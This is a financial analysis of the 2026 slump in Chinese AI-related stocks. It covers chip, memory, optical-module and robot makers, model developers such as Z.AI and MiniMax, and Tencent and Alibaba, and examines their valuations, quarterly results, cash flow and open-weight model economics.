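How much investors in the same fund gained or lost depended on when they bought. Suppose that four investors each put 100,000 yuan into a fund that tracks the STAR 50, ignoring fees. By late October, the one who bought at the start of January had almost exactly 100,000 yuan, and the one who bought on 3 April had about 105,000. The one who bought on 29 May had 76,000, and the one who bought at the close on 30 June had 60,000. All four holdings fell 40 per cent from the peak, and the $480 billion includes all of those falls, but only the last two investors lost much of the money they had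 put in.

An early buyer who could have sold in June for 176,000 yuan, and perhaps borrowed or spent on the strength of that value, is still worse off than they expected to be. By 22 November, الاقتصادية was reporting that all three technology indexes were below their level at the start of the year, so even some fairly early buyers were losing money they had paid in.

Investors who sold near the peak kept the cash that late buyers paid them. Reuters reported that the sellers included state-backed investors, who sold during rallies to restrain the gains. Chen Wensheng, a small business owner from the southern province of Hainan, bought during the rally and had losses by October. Chen had been encouraged by what looked like official support for companies such as the robot maker Unitree.

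However, most of the $480 billion did not pass from one person to another. Market value applies the price of the latest trade to every share, including those that founders, parent companies and state funds have held since before the listing. Many of these owners paid a small fraction of the June price, and they could not all have sold at that price because trying to would have driven it down. Part of the $1.2 trillion was therefore never available as cash, and losing it hurt its owners less than losing the same amount in cash would have. An investor who bought with borrowed money is in a much worse position, because the lender can demand repayment when the shares fall, which can force the investor to sell at a loss.

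The companies may well have been earning more after the crash than before it. The STAR 50's trailing price-earnings ratio fell from nearly 250 at its high to around 100 in late October, according to the Reuters analysis. The ratio fell 60 per cent while the index fell 40 per cent, so if both price-earnings figures were calculated the same way, the underlying profits rose by about half. Some of that rise could come from September's change in the index's members, or from loss-making companies losing less. Even so, the $480 billion was probably not money the companies had lost in business.

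A lower share price does affect a company that needs new money, because it has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. A company worth 100 billion yuan that wants to raise 10 billion has to issue new shares equal to 10 per cent of its existing ones. After a 40 per cent fall it has to issue nearly 17 per cent, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. This may hardly matter to a profitable chip maker with cash in the bank, but it matters much more to a young company that spends more than it earns and had counted on selling shares to cover the difference.

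## Makers of AI chips, optical components and robots

Shares in China's AI hardware makers fell steeply in the second half of 2026, but Cambricon, MetaX, Moore Threads, CXMT and Zhongji Innolight all more than doubled their third-quarter revenue from a year earlier, and all five made a net profit. SMIC, Hua Hong, Eoptolink and Unitree may not have done as well.

| Company | Main product | Share price | Third quarter of 2026, against a year earlier |
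|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | AI processors | Down 37 per cent from late June to 23 October; down 2.4 per cent on 4 December | Revenue up 104 per cent; net profit up 148 per cent to 1.40 billion yuan |
| MetaX | AI processors | Up about 700 per cent on debut in December 2025; down 56 per cent from July high to 30 October | Revenue up 367 per cent; net profit 27 million yuan |
| Moore Threads | AI processors | Up about 400 per cent on debut in 2025; halved between July and late October | Revenue up 1,774 per cent; net profit 49 million yuan, after a loss |
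| SMIC | Contract chipmaking | Down 4.9 per cent on 28 July and 2.6 per cent on 4 December | – |
| Hua Hong | Contract chipmaking | Down more than 10 per cent on the morning of 30 July | – |
| CXMT | Memory chips | Up 466 per cent on debut in July; down 24 per cent in October | Revenue up 613 per cent; net profit 54.4 billion yuan, after a loss |
| Innolight | Optical modules | Down about 60 per cent from summer high to late October; down 9.1 per cent on 4 December | Revenue up 172 per cent; net profit up 174 per cent to 8.59 billion yuan |
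| Eoptolink | Optical modules | Down about 60 per cent from summer high to late October; down 8.2 per cent on 4 December | – |
| Unitree | Robots | Up 460 per cent on debut in August; halved by late October | – |

### AI processors

Cambricon, MetaX and Moore Threads design processors that train and run AI models. Their customers include internet companies, AI laboratories, telecom operators and computing centres, so their sales depend on how fast those customers add computing power and how often they choose Chinese chips over foreign ones. MetaX and Moore Threads make graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells.

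Cambricon, which listed in 2020, fell less than its two younger rivals. By 23 October, when it published its results, its shares had fallen 37.1 per cent from their late-June high, according to 郑's *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (2026). They rose on the next trading day and closed at 968 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). These figures imply a June high of about 1,480 yuan. In May the company had issued 4.9 new shares for every ten that investors held, according to its quarterly accounts (寒武纪, *2026年第三季度报告*, 2026). Such an issue lowers the price of each share without reducing the total value of investors' holdings. Because it came before the June high, it does not exaggerate the later fall, but it does distort comparisons with prices from early in the year.

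Cambricon's third-quarter revenue was 3.53 billion yuan and its net profit 1.40 billion, both the highest of any quarter since it listed. Its 628 million shares were worth about 930 billion yuan at the June high and 610 billion on 26 October. Multiplying the latest quarter's profit by four gives a price-earnings ratio of about 166 at the high and 108 in October, so investors who bought in October were still paying for many years of growth.

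Cambricon has set itself an equally ambitious target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue from 2026 to 2028. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about 13 billion, and the company will need to average more than 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, over three times the 2026 figure.

MetaX is a more extreme case, because most of the rise in its share price happened in one day. It listed on the STAR Market on 17 December 2025, and investors in the offering paid 104.66 yuan a share, according to 凤凰网's *财报揭秘室｜沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). The Reuters analysis gives the first-day gain as 700 per cent, which would have taken the price to nearly 840 yuan. The July high of 1,033 yuan was only about a quarter above that. By 30 October the price was 450 yuan, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026). Investors who bought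 late on the first day had by then lost nearly half their money, though the shares were still worth more than four times their price in the offering.

Like other Chinese companies, MetaX reports both net profit and a core profit that excludes investment gains and losses, subsidies and other items that do not recur every year. In the third quarter it made a core profit of 308 million yuan on revenue of 1.5 billion, more than its revenue for the whole first half. But it also lost 383 million yuan on financial assets, which cut its net profit to 27 million. In the first half it had gained 926 million on such assets. MetaX had told investors that it had greatly increased its investments in companies along its supply chain. If their value fell with the rest of the sector, the crash reduced MetaX's reported profit even though its chip business was improving.

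Shares in Moore Threads rose about 400 per cent on their debut in 2025 and, like those of MetaX, halved between July and late October 2026. The company's prospectus had forecast a profit in 2027 at the earliest, but in the third quarter of 2026 it made a net profit of 49 million yuan and its first quarterly core profit, of 20 million yuan, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). Revenue was 1,774 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, when sales were only about 83 million yuan, so the 55 per cent growth from the second quarter of 2026 to the third is a better guide. Moore Threads also plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with JD Cloud, the cloud business of an online retailer.

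Some large foreign banks were buying Moore Threads shares as the price fell. UBS tripled its holding between the end of June and the end of September, and Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan joined the ten largest holders of its freely tradable shares. Banks can hold shares to serve clients or offset other trades, so these purchases are weak evidence of the banks' own opinion of the company.

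### Chip manufacturing

SMIC and Hua Hong make chips to other companies' designs. AI demand reaches them through customers that design processors but have no factories of their own. Both also make many chips for phones, cars and household appliances, and Hua Hong specialises in older manufacturing processes, which suit power and control chips better than AI processors. Their sales therefore depend less on AI than Cambricon's do.

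Investors seem to have partly taken this into account with SMIC. Its shares had joined the spring rally, gaining more than 11 per cent on 25 May alone. On 28 July they fell 4.92 per cent, according to the Thai news service RYT9, while Cambricon fell 9.11 per cent and the memory-chip designer GigaDevice 10 per cent. But on the morning of 30 July, Hua Hong lost more than 10 per cent, about as much as Cambricon, 每日经济新闻 reported. On 4 December SMIC and Cambricon fell by almost the same amount. These few sessions do not show how far SMIC or Hua Hong fell over the half-year, but they suggest that investors sold chip shares of every kind when selling was heavy.

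### Memory

CXMT makes DRAM, the fast memory that holds the data a computer is working on. It is the world's fourth-largest supplier, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026). AI servers use a lot of DRAM, and the largest manufacturers have shifted some of their production to meet that demand. The resulting shortage raised the prices that all memory sellers, including CXMT, could charge.

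CXMT began trading on 27 July, in the last week of the STAR 50's worst month, but its shares did not fall sharply until October. They initially rose 466 per cent above the issue price. By the time CXMT listed, shares in another leading mainland memory company had halved in a month, erasing more than 300 billion yuan in value, 每日经济新闻 reported. CXMT gained 7.49 per cent in August and lost 5.55 per cent in September, according to *净赚544亿元！A股市值前三长鑫科技第三季度净利环比再增，董事会通过10亿至20亿元回购计划* (文, 2026). It then fell 23.71 per cent in October, to 41.80 yuan.

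The fall of "more than a quarter" that Reuters reported thus covers about a month, not the whole period since the debut. At the end of October CXMT was worth 2.84 trillion yuan, roughly 14 per cent less than on its first day, and its shares still traded at nearly five times the issue price. But 郑 (2026) calculated in *长鑫科技第三季度营收超千亿，但净利润环比仅增长3%* that the October loss came to more than 880 billion yuan (about $130 billion). The STAR 50's $480 billion does not include this loss. On 15 October Industrial and Commercial Bank of China also overtook CXMT as the most valuable company on the mainland market.

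One of the worst days was Monday 19 October, when CXMT's shares fell almost 9 per cent at one point, to 41 yuan, the lowest since their first day of trading, according to 中金在线's *长鑫科技盘中跌逾8%！前三季度预盈超1300亿，Q3净利环比增幅大幅放缓* (2026). The previous Friday the company had forecast a profit of more than 130 billion yuan for the first nine months of the year, after a loss in the same period of 2025, but the forecast implied that profit had barely grown from the second quarter to the third. The full accounts confirmed this, with third-quarter net profit of 54.4 billion yuan, only 3 per cent more than in the second quarter, when profit had more than doubled from the first. The slowdown did not extend to the whole industry, since revenue at the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix rose 32 per cent over the same quarter, compared with 19 per cent at CXMT.

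CXMT's price-earnings ratio was about 13 in late October, using the third quarter's profit multiplied by four. Cambricon's ratio on the same basis was eight times as high. CXMT's was lower probably because investors expect memory prices to fall again, as they have after past shortages. CXMT's gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, was 89.5 per cent, so goods that sold for 100 yuan cost 10.5 yuan to produce. If memory prices halved and nothing else changed, the same goods would sell for 50 yuan and gross profit would drop from 89.5 yuan to 39.5, a fall of 56 per cent. Investors who expect lower prices could therefore reasonably sell the shares even while profits are at a record.

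CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, responded by proposing that the company buy back 1 to 2 billion yuan of its shares. The plan could hardly have supported the share price. It would cover 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of the shares at the highest price it allows, and CXMT cannot start buying until late January 2027, six months after its listing.

### Optical components

Innolight and Eoptolink make the optical modules that carry data between servers. A large AI model runs on thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Yu (2026) argued in *Zhongji Innolight's 1.6T surge shows AI networking is becoming next hyperscaler bottleneck* that as clusters grow, optical links are becoming as serious a constraint as processors, memory and electricity. Demand is moving to faster modules, which carry 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits per second.

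Innolight earned more than half of its 2025 revenue in the United States, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Optical Parts Maker Zhongji Innolight Seeks Record IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). The processor makers, by contrast, sell mainly to Chinese customers. Innolight's American sales exposed it to American spending plans and to Washington's moves against Chinese data-centre equipment.

Innolight and Eoptolink shares rose fastest in the spring and fell furthest afterwards. By late October both were about 60 per cent below their June and July highs. Much of the decline came in a few sessions. On 28 July Innolight lost 15.69 per cent and Eoptolink 17.13 per cent, nearly twice as much as Cambricon. Two days later Innolight's Shenzhen shares were down another 12 per cent at one stage, according to China Money Network's *Zhongji Innolight IPO Debuts Weakly in Hong Kong Amid Semiconductor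 Stock Retreat* (2026). ChinaTechNews reported that the combined value of Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambricon fell by more than $50 billion on 30 July.

Innolight, already listed in Shenzhen, began trading in Hong Kong the same day after raising HK$53.4 billion ($6.8 billion) from a sale of new shares. Temasek, JPMorgan Asset Management and Alibaba had agreed to take part in the sale, and Dickie Wong of the broker uSMART Securities had forecast a promising debut. The shares opened at HK$971, below the offer price of HK$980, and within hours were trading at HK$902, down 8 per cent from the offer price, China Money Network reported.

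Innolight's business kept growing through the crash. Third-quarter revenue rose 172 per cent to 27.8 billion yuan and net profit rose 174 per cent to 8.6 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). In three months the company earned about three quarters of what it had earned in all of 2025. Investors who sold in July because they thought demand was already weak were wrong about the following quarter. Those who feared that American customers would later cut their spending or lose permission to buy could still be right, because quarterly accounts only record modules already delivered.

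The optical shares were still the most volatile of the group in early December. On 4 December Innolight and Eoptolink both fell more than three times as much as Cambricon and SMIC, according to RYT9. Share prices in Seoul and Tokyo also fell that day after a report that revenue at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had missed its target. The pattern makes sense if investors see Innolight and Eoptolink as suppliers to the American boom and Cambricon as a supplier to the Chinese one. Both optical shares were probably more than 60 per cent below their highs by then. The ChiNext index, in which they have large weights, had lost nearly a fifth between mid-October and late November. If they fell in line with it, they were about two thirds below their highs even before 4 December.

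### Robots

Unitree makes humanoid and four-legged robots, which need AI to recognise objects and move through unmapped places. The robots are now known mainly for demonstrations, but investors hope that better AI models will enable them to do useful work. State-backed funds had invested in Unitree before its listing.

Small investors applied for 8,000 times the number of shares set aside for them in the offering. China Economic Review reported that the price rose 460 per cent on the first day of trading in August, at a time when investors were heavily selling shares in other robot makers. The price had halved by late October.

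Most applicants received no shares in the offering, and whether investors gained or lost depended on whether they did. An investor who bought shares for 10,000 yuan in the offering would have held 56,000 yuan's worth at the end of the first day. If the halving is counted from there, those shares would have been worth 28,000 yuan in late October, still nearly three times the original stake. Someone who bought the same shares for 56,000 yuan on the first day would have lost 28,000 yuan.

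Unitree's fall looks like a correction of a first-day price that bore little relation to its business, and the same is partly true of MetaX's. Unitree started trading only in August, when the STAR 50 was already well below its peak, so its shares could not have been reversing gains from the spring rally.

### Cash, inventories and margins

The processor makers' profits rose much faster than their cash receipts. In the first nine months of 2026, Moore Threads spent 3.3 billion yuan more on its operations than it received from them, a gap about equal to its revenue for the period. MetaX had a net outflow of 1.3 billion yuan. Cambricon had a net inflow of 228 million yuan, far less than its profit of 3.7 billion, and a small outflow in the third quarter.

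Most of the difference went into unsold chips and materials and advance payments to suppliers. Cambricon's inventories rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.7 billion at the end of September, and its prepayments from 0.7 billion to 3.0 billion, according to *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026). At the third quarter's rate of sales, those inventories would last ten months if Cambricon sold them at cost, and longer at its normal margins. Moore Threads held 3.4 billion yuan of inventories, slightly more than its nine-month revenue. MetaX's prepayments nearly tripled to 2.3 billion.

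A company that expects its sales to triple and worries about getting enough manufacturing capacity has good reason to buy inventory early. Cambricon's revenue target is consistent with that. But if customers delay their data centres, or a newer chip makes the current one hard to sell, the company will have to write down that inventory and its profits will fall quickly. The third-quarter accounts are not enough to predict which will happen, but they show that the companies had committed a lot of money to continued growth before their share prices finished falling.

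The two younger companies also have less time to correct mistakes. MetaX's cash fell from 6.7 billion yuan in January to 3.9 billion in September. At the recent rate of operating outflow, that could last about two years, excluding further investments. Cambricon has relied more on credit from its suppliers, and its liabilities rose from 12 to 32 per cent of its assets in nine months.

Wang Zhuo, a fund manager at Shanghai Zhuozhu Investment Management, told Reuters that chip makers and AI suppliers would end up in a price war, as other Chinese manufacturers had. Falling margins would be the first sign of one. Moore Threads' gross margin fell from 61.9 to 53.7 per cent in a year (卜, 2026, *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*), though a different mix of products or higher supply costs could also explain the drop. Cambricon reported a high and stable margin, and CXMT's rose by almost two percentage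 points from the second quarter to the third. Any price war had barely begun by the end of September.

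## AI model developers and internet companies

The share price of Z.AI, a developer that sells little besides access to its AI models, fell about 90 per cent between late June and late November 2026. Tencent and Alibaba also build models but earn most of their money from games, advertising, online shops and payments. Their shares fell 12 and 15 per cent respectively over roughly the same period, after larger falls in the first half of the year. Revenue grew at all three companies, much faster at Z.AI than at the others.

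| Company | Share price | Revenue, against a year earlier | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | High of HK$2,980 on 22 June; HK$329 on the morning of 24 November; down 15 per cent on 25 November | First half: 954 million yuan, up 400 per cent | Operating loss of 2.15 billion yuan |
| MiniMax | Down more than 8 per cent during trading on 25 November | First half: $117 million, up 283 per cent | Net loss of $358 million |
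| Tencent | HK$373 on 18 November, 45 per cent below its high of October 2025 | Third quarter: 207.3 billion yuan, up 8 per cent | Operating profit of 59.1 billion yuan, down 7 per cent |
| Alibaba | About HK$81 on 19 November, down 43 per cent for the year | Third quarter: 271.5 billion yuan, up 10 per cent | Operating profit of 29.1 billion yuan, up 443 per cent |

### Z.AI and MiniMax

Z.AI, also called Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas, listed in Hong Kong in January at HK$116.20 a share. On 22 June the price touched HK$2,980, more than 25 times the listing price, and the company was worth over HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Most other Hong Kong technology shares were falling at the time. Z.AI's shares then started falling before the mainland market did. They were down to HK$2,092 by 26 June, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股智谱跌超10%* (2026), and the STAR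 50 reached its highest close four days later.

Z.AI's share price was HK$1,195 at the end of August and HK$491.40 on the morning of 30 October, according to 东方财富网's *智谱一度跌超10%* (2026). On 24 November it rose 15 per cent in early trading but was down 3 per cent, at HK$329.40, before noon, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). The next day, 东方财富网's *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (2026) reported a fall of more than 11 per cent in early afternoon, and Faisal gives the full day's loss as 15.1 per cent. That would put the shares near HK$280, about 90 per cent below the June high but still more than twice the offer price. These prices are not adjusted for share splits, so if Z.AI split its shares in the autumn, the fall since August is smaller than it looks.

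Z.AI's business grew throughout. The company used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. It now earns 86.5 per cent through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model, with customers paying for each use. API revenue rose from about 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million a year later, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Much of the new demand came from programming, which uses many tokens, the fragments of text that models process and generate and that developers charge for.

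Z.AI's net loss shrank from 2.36 billion yuan to 2.07 billion, but this figure includes changes in the book value of financial instruments. The adjusted loss, which excludes those changes and share-based pay, grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion. The operating loss also widened, to 2.15 billion. 虎嗅网 calculated that Z.AI's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan over the year and its research spending by about 540 million. However, the adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1.

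Z.AI's revenue may be much higher in the second half of the year. Management told investors that annualised revenue from the API platform had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August, up from $1 billion in early July. The August figure is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the company took in about 900 million yuan in August, nearly as much as in the whole first half. One strong month may not last, but using it as the basis for annual revenue makes the company's valuation look much lower. At the end of August Z.AI was worth HK$556 billion (about $71 billion), which was some 250 times its annualised first-half revenue but about 45 times its annualised August revenue. At the share price of 24 November, with the same number of shares, its market value was about 12 times annualised August revenue.

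By November, investors were paying a much more ordinary price for each dollar of sales, down from an extraordinary one, even though the business was not shrinking.

MiniMax, the other large model developer listed in Hong Kong, has a thinner margin. It made a gross profit of $20.8 million on first-half revenue of $117 million, a gross margin of 18 per cent, according to 东方财富网's *MINIMAX公布财报* (2026). Now TV's finance channel reported that the net loss fell 11 per cent to $358 million but widened on an adjusted basis. A director at the broker Galaxy Securities told the channel that the results were worse than expected and that MiniMax would struggle to build any lasting advantage over richer rivals. The shares still traded at around 50 times sales in late August, according to METROHK's *MINIMAX虧損收窄11% 收入暴升2.8倍* (2026).

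### Tencent

Tencent's operating profit fell 7 per cent in the third quarter, to 59.1 billion yuan from 63.6 billion a year earlier, according to its results announcement of 18 November. Analysts had expected 66.6 billion, according to 金融界's *腾讯：Q3营收低于预期，调整后净利同比下降6%* (2026). Net profit rose 0.8 per cent, but only because gains on investments and similar items increased from 2.8 billion yuan to 10.1 billion.

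By Tencent's own accounting, the fall came from AI spending. The company also published an operating profit that excludes its newer AI products, including the Hunyuan models, the Yuanbao chatbot and WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. On that basis, profit rose 8 per cent to 83.3 billion yuan (凤凰网, *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初*, 2026). With those products included, it was 68.1 billion, so they cost Tencent about 15 billion yuan more than they earned, compared with roughly 4.5 billion a year earlier. Tencent decided how to divide the costs, and may count an AI tool that improves its advertising as part of the older business. But the 15 billion yuan gap is close to UBS's estimate, made before the results, that AI running costs for the quarter would be about 16 billion.

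Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment, turned negative in the third quarter, with an outflow of 69.1 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). Operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan, while Tencent paid 65.1 billion for capital spending (servers, buildings and other long-lived assets) and 6.6 billion for media content and leases.

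Tencent's operations brought in so little cash because the company had paid in advance for computing power. Without those payments, free cash flow would have been a positive 16.9 billion yuan, which implies advances of 86 billion. Together, the advances and capital spending came to about 150 billion yuan in three months, or nearly three quarters of revenue. This is partly a matter of timing, since Tencent will not have to pay again for computing it has already bought. Counted when Tencent took on the cost instead of when it paid, capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure of a year earlier and well above the 55.4 billion analysts had expected.

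Tencent's AI spending has produced some results. The company said that more than ten million people used WorkBuddy each day and that together they consumed over 100 trillion tokens, which works out at around ten million tokens a person. Such heavy use is costly to serve. Advertising revenue rose 19 per cent, which Tencent links partly to better AI recommendations. 凤凰网 noted that the company has not given a limit on the spending or a date by which it should pay off. The broker Guosen Securities expects heavy investment to continue through 2027 and cut its forecast of Tencent's 2028 profit by 12 per cent.

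Faisal wrote that Tencent lost its place as China's most valuable listed company to the state banks ICBC and Agricultural Bank of China because of the results. The change of rank is plausible. At HK$372.80 a share, Tencent was worth about HK$3.4 trillion, or 2.9 trillion yuan. CXMT was worth nearly as much at the end of October, and ICBC had already overtaken CXMT by then. But the results can have played only a small part, because Tencent published them after the market closed on 18 November. Its shares had already touched their lowest price of the year that day, after falling about 40 per cent since January while bank shares rose.

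Most of that fall came before the mainland crash began. Tencent traded at HK$423.60 on 25 June, according to *Hang Seng Index briefly slips below 23,000 as Alibaba leads tech sell-off* (Zhang, 2026). By 18 November it had fallen 12 per cent from that price.

### Alibaba

About three quarters of the year's fall in Alibaba's Hong Kong shares, measured in Hong Kong dollars, also came before July. The shares began the year at HK$141.77 and had fallen to HK$95.20 by 25 June, when they dropped 4.2 per cent as the American developer Anthropic accused the company of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models. They had lost another 15 per cent by the close on 19 November.

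Alibaba's headline profits are a poor guide to how its AI business is doing. In the June quarter, net profit fell 76 per cent and capital spending rose 75 per cent, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In the September quarter, net profit rose 213 per cent to 64.4 billion yuan, but interest and investment gains alone were 73.3 billion, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Without such items, profit was 19.9 billion, up 92 per cent but well below the 26.6 billion that analysts expected. Operating profit multiplied mainly because heavy spending on food-delivery subsidies had reduced it a year before.

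Alibaba's cloud and computing services, which rent out processing power and sell access to models, brought in 61 billion yuan, up 53 per cent. Their adjusted profit rose 121 per cent to 8.8 billion. The unit that develops the Qwen models and the apps built on them took in 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, three times its loss a year earlier but less than the 13.9 billion it lost in the June quarter. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, explained that the Qwen app costs more to run as more people use it, which was much less true of older internet services.

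The two units made a combined profit of about 0.6 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025 and lost 1.7 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Alibaba's AI business as a whole was close to breaking even before the cost of expansion, but its results were getting worse. Most of the money goes to expansion. Capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan, and free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said that the company can recover its investment in AI computing within three years. For that to happen, the 118 billion yuan it spent in the June and September quarters would have to return almost 10 billion a quarter. The entire cloud business made a profit of 8.8 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that profit is after depreciation on existing equipment and much of the new equipment is probably not yet in use, but it does show how much growth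 the plan needs.

Alibaba's capital spending fell by a quarter between the June and September quarters, and Faisal reported that the company had signaled a peak. On the results call, Wu said that the company might lower its long-term building plans and that capital spending could fall to some extent, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. But Wu also said that 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be the company's largest phase of continuous investment. These statements are consistent if Alibaba now plans to spend less than it had planned but more than it does today. The drop in one quarter is weak evidence of a peak, since Alibaba attributes changes in its spending partly to the timing of purchases and the rising price of chip components, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). June may turn out to have been the highest quarter, but Wu did not go as far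 as saying that spending had peaked.

Investors do not seem to have taken the news badly. Alibaba's shares gained 2.4 per cent in Hong Kong on the morning after the results, while the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 3.9 per cent. In New York the night before, the shares had risen at first but closed down 1.3 per cent.

### NetEase, Kuaishou and Meituan

Shares in NetEase, which mainly makes games, fell almost 18 per cent on the morning of 20 November, according to a headline carried with 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). Tencent and Alibaba had far smaller one-day losses around their results. Meituan fell 4.3 per cent on 25 November, when the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 2.6 per cent. It competes with Alibaba's subsidised food-delivery service, so its share price is a doubtful measure of confidence in AI.

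Kuaishou, a short-video company that also sells an AI video generator called Kling, disappointed investors too. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that it had stopped giving forecasts and disclosing its AI revenue. Companies rarely stop reporting a number that is growing well, so investors probably concluded that Kuaishou's AI revenue was not. Companies can also stop for other reasons, such as a change in how they divide their business.

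Third-quarter revenue for companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index was 1.1 per cent below analysts' estimates, the largest shortfall in two years. Analysts lowered their profit forecasts by 2.5 per cent from their October highs. Both figures are small compared with the index's 38 per cent fall over the year. Faisal wrote that the earnings season showed how little AI spending was turning into profit, which is fair for Tencent and Alibaba's model unit. But the two companies' older businesses were also growing slowly. Alibaba's fees from merchants on its main shopping sites fell 5 per cent, or rose 1 per cent on the old accounting, and its international shopping business shrank by 8 per cent.

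### Can open-weight models pay for themselves?

According to Schwartz, the Financial Times starts its argument from the Chinese practice of releasing open-weight models. Z.AI has released the weights of many of its GLM models, and Alibaba has done the same for much of its Qwen series.

A developer's two main costs are training a model, which is a large one-time expense, and running it, which costs a little for every request. If the weights are private, customers can buy access only from the developer or its partners, so the developer can charge well above the running cost to recover the cost of training. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can download them and sell access to the same model. That company has no training costs to recover, so it can profit at a lower price, and the developer has to come close to matching that price or lose customers.

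Prices then drift towards the cost of running the model. Because many customers can easily switch models, cheap open models also put pressure on private ones, including those from American companies, which is why the Financial Times describes "intense price competition" on both sides of the Pacific. Sales now cover the electricity and the chips but leave little over. The next model usually costs more to train than the last, so the developer has to get the money from a profitable parent company or from investors. If investors expect the next model's price to fall in the same way, they will pay less for the shares, which makes it even harder to raise money.

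Z.AI's accounts are consistent with much of this. In the first half of 2026 it made a gross profit of about 200 million yuan on API revenue of 825 million, a margin of 24.6 per cent, and spent more than ten times that profit, 2.13 billion, on research and development. MiniMax's gross margin is even lower. Z.AI said that its cost per token had fallen 80 per cent since the start of the year. At unchanged prices, that saving would give a break-even business a margin of 80 per cent. Z.AI's API business almost exactly broke even in the first half of 2025, yet its margin a year later averaged only 24.6 per cent. Some of the gap arises because the periods being compared differ, and some may reflect a change in which models customers used, but Z.AI appears to have passed much of the saving on to customers through lower prices.

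The same accounts contain the best evidence against the argument. If competition were driving prices down to running costs, the margin should have stayed near zero, but it rose by 25 percentage points. Z.AI's token traffic also grew more than fortyfold, and even a thin margin can fund a lot of research when sales are large enough. At August's rate of revenue and the first half's margin, the API business would produce about 1.3 billion yuan of gross profit in six months, three fifths of what the company spent on research in the first half. Covering all of it would require revenue to rise by about another 60 per cent, as it had just done between early July and the end of August. This calculation holds research spending constant, although it grew by a third in the past year and will not stay flat. Even with that growth, the gap between gross profit and research spending was closing fast.

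The scarcity of processing power, which Chinese companies do charge for, also weakens the argument. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64 per cent, with a rising profit margin. Wu expects growth in cloud revenue to slow to between 30 and 45 per cent in 2027 because of export controls and uncertain supplies, not a lack of buyers or falling prices. Sellers of something scarce can usually maintain their prices, but this mostly benefits companies that own data centres, while laboratories that rent computing have to pay those prices.

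The argument is therefore strongest for independent developers such as Z.AI and MiniMax. It is weaker for Alibaba and Tencent, which can use free models to sell cloud services. It is unclear whether those services can earn enough to cover the cost of the two companies' model work, though Alibaba's nearly did. The argument has trouble explaining the timing of the share price moves, because Z.AI was also giving away models and losing money in the spring, when its shares rose 25-fold. Nor can it explain much of the fall in chip shares unless developers and cloud companies cut their orders, and Tencent was buying computing capacity faster than ever in the third quarter.

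### Data centres and other projects

The clearest documented setback to a project is the possible cut to Alibaba's data-centre target, which Wu described in November. The company had planned to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. 钛媒体's account of the call does not link the possible cut to any particular site, chip order or model. Wu attributed this to changes in computing policy in several regions, chiefly new American limits on advanced chips abroad, and did not cite a low share price.

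Caixin reported that Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing after 2027 to come from chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head, and that it intends to invest heavily in producing more of them. T-Head's next processor, the Zhenwu V900, is due on the market in the first quarter of 2027. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", Wu said, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). If that continues, some orders that would have gone to foreign suppliers will go to Chinese factories, which could help the chip companies whose shares had fallen. The 2027 spending plans will be delayed if the new chips arrive late or in small numbers. Wu does not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

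Large companies could also still raise money after the July crash. In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares and said it would put all the proceeds into AI, mostly infrastructure. Tencent has paid 86 billion yuan in advance for computing it has yet to use. Both companies still appeared to consider AI projects worthwhile despite the fall in AI shares. Independent developers have less freedom. Z.AI's research costs are more than twice its first-half revenue, and at HK$329 a share it would have to sell more than three times as many shares to raise a given sum as it would have at the end of August.

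## Funds, small investors and new share listings

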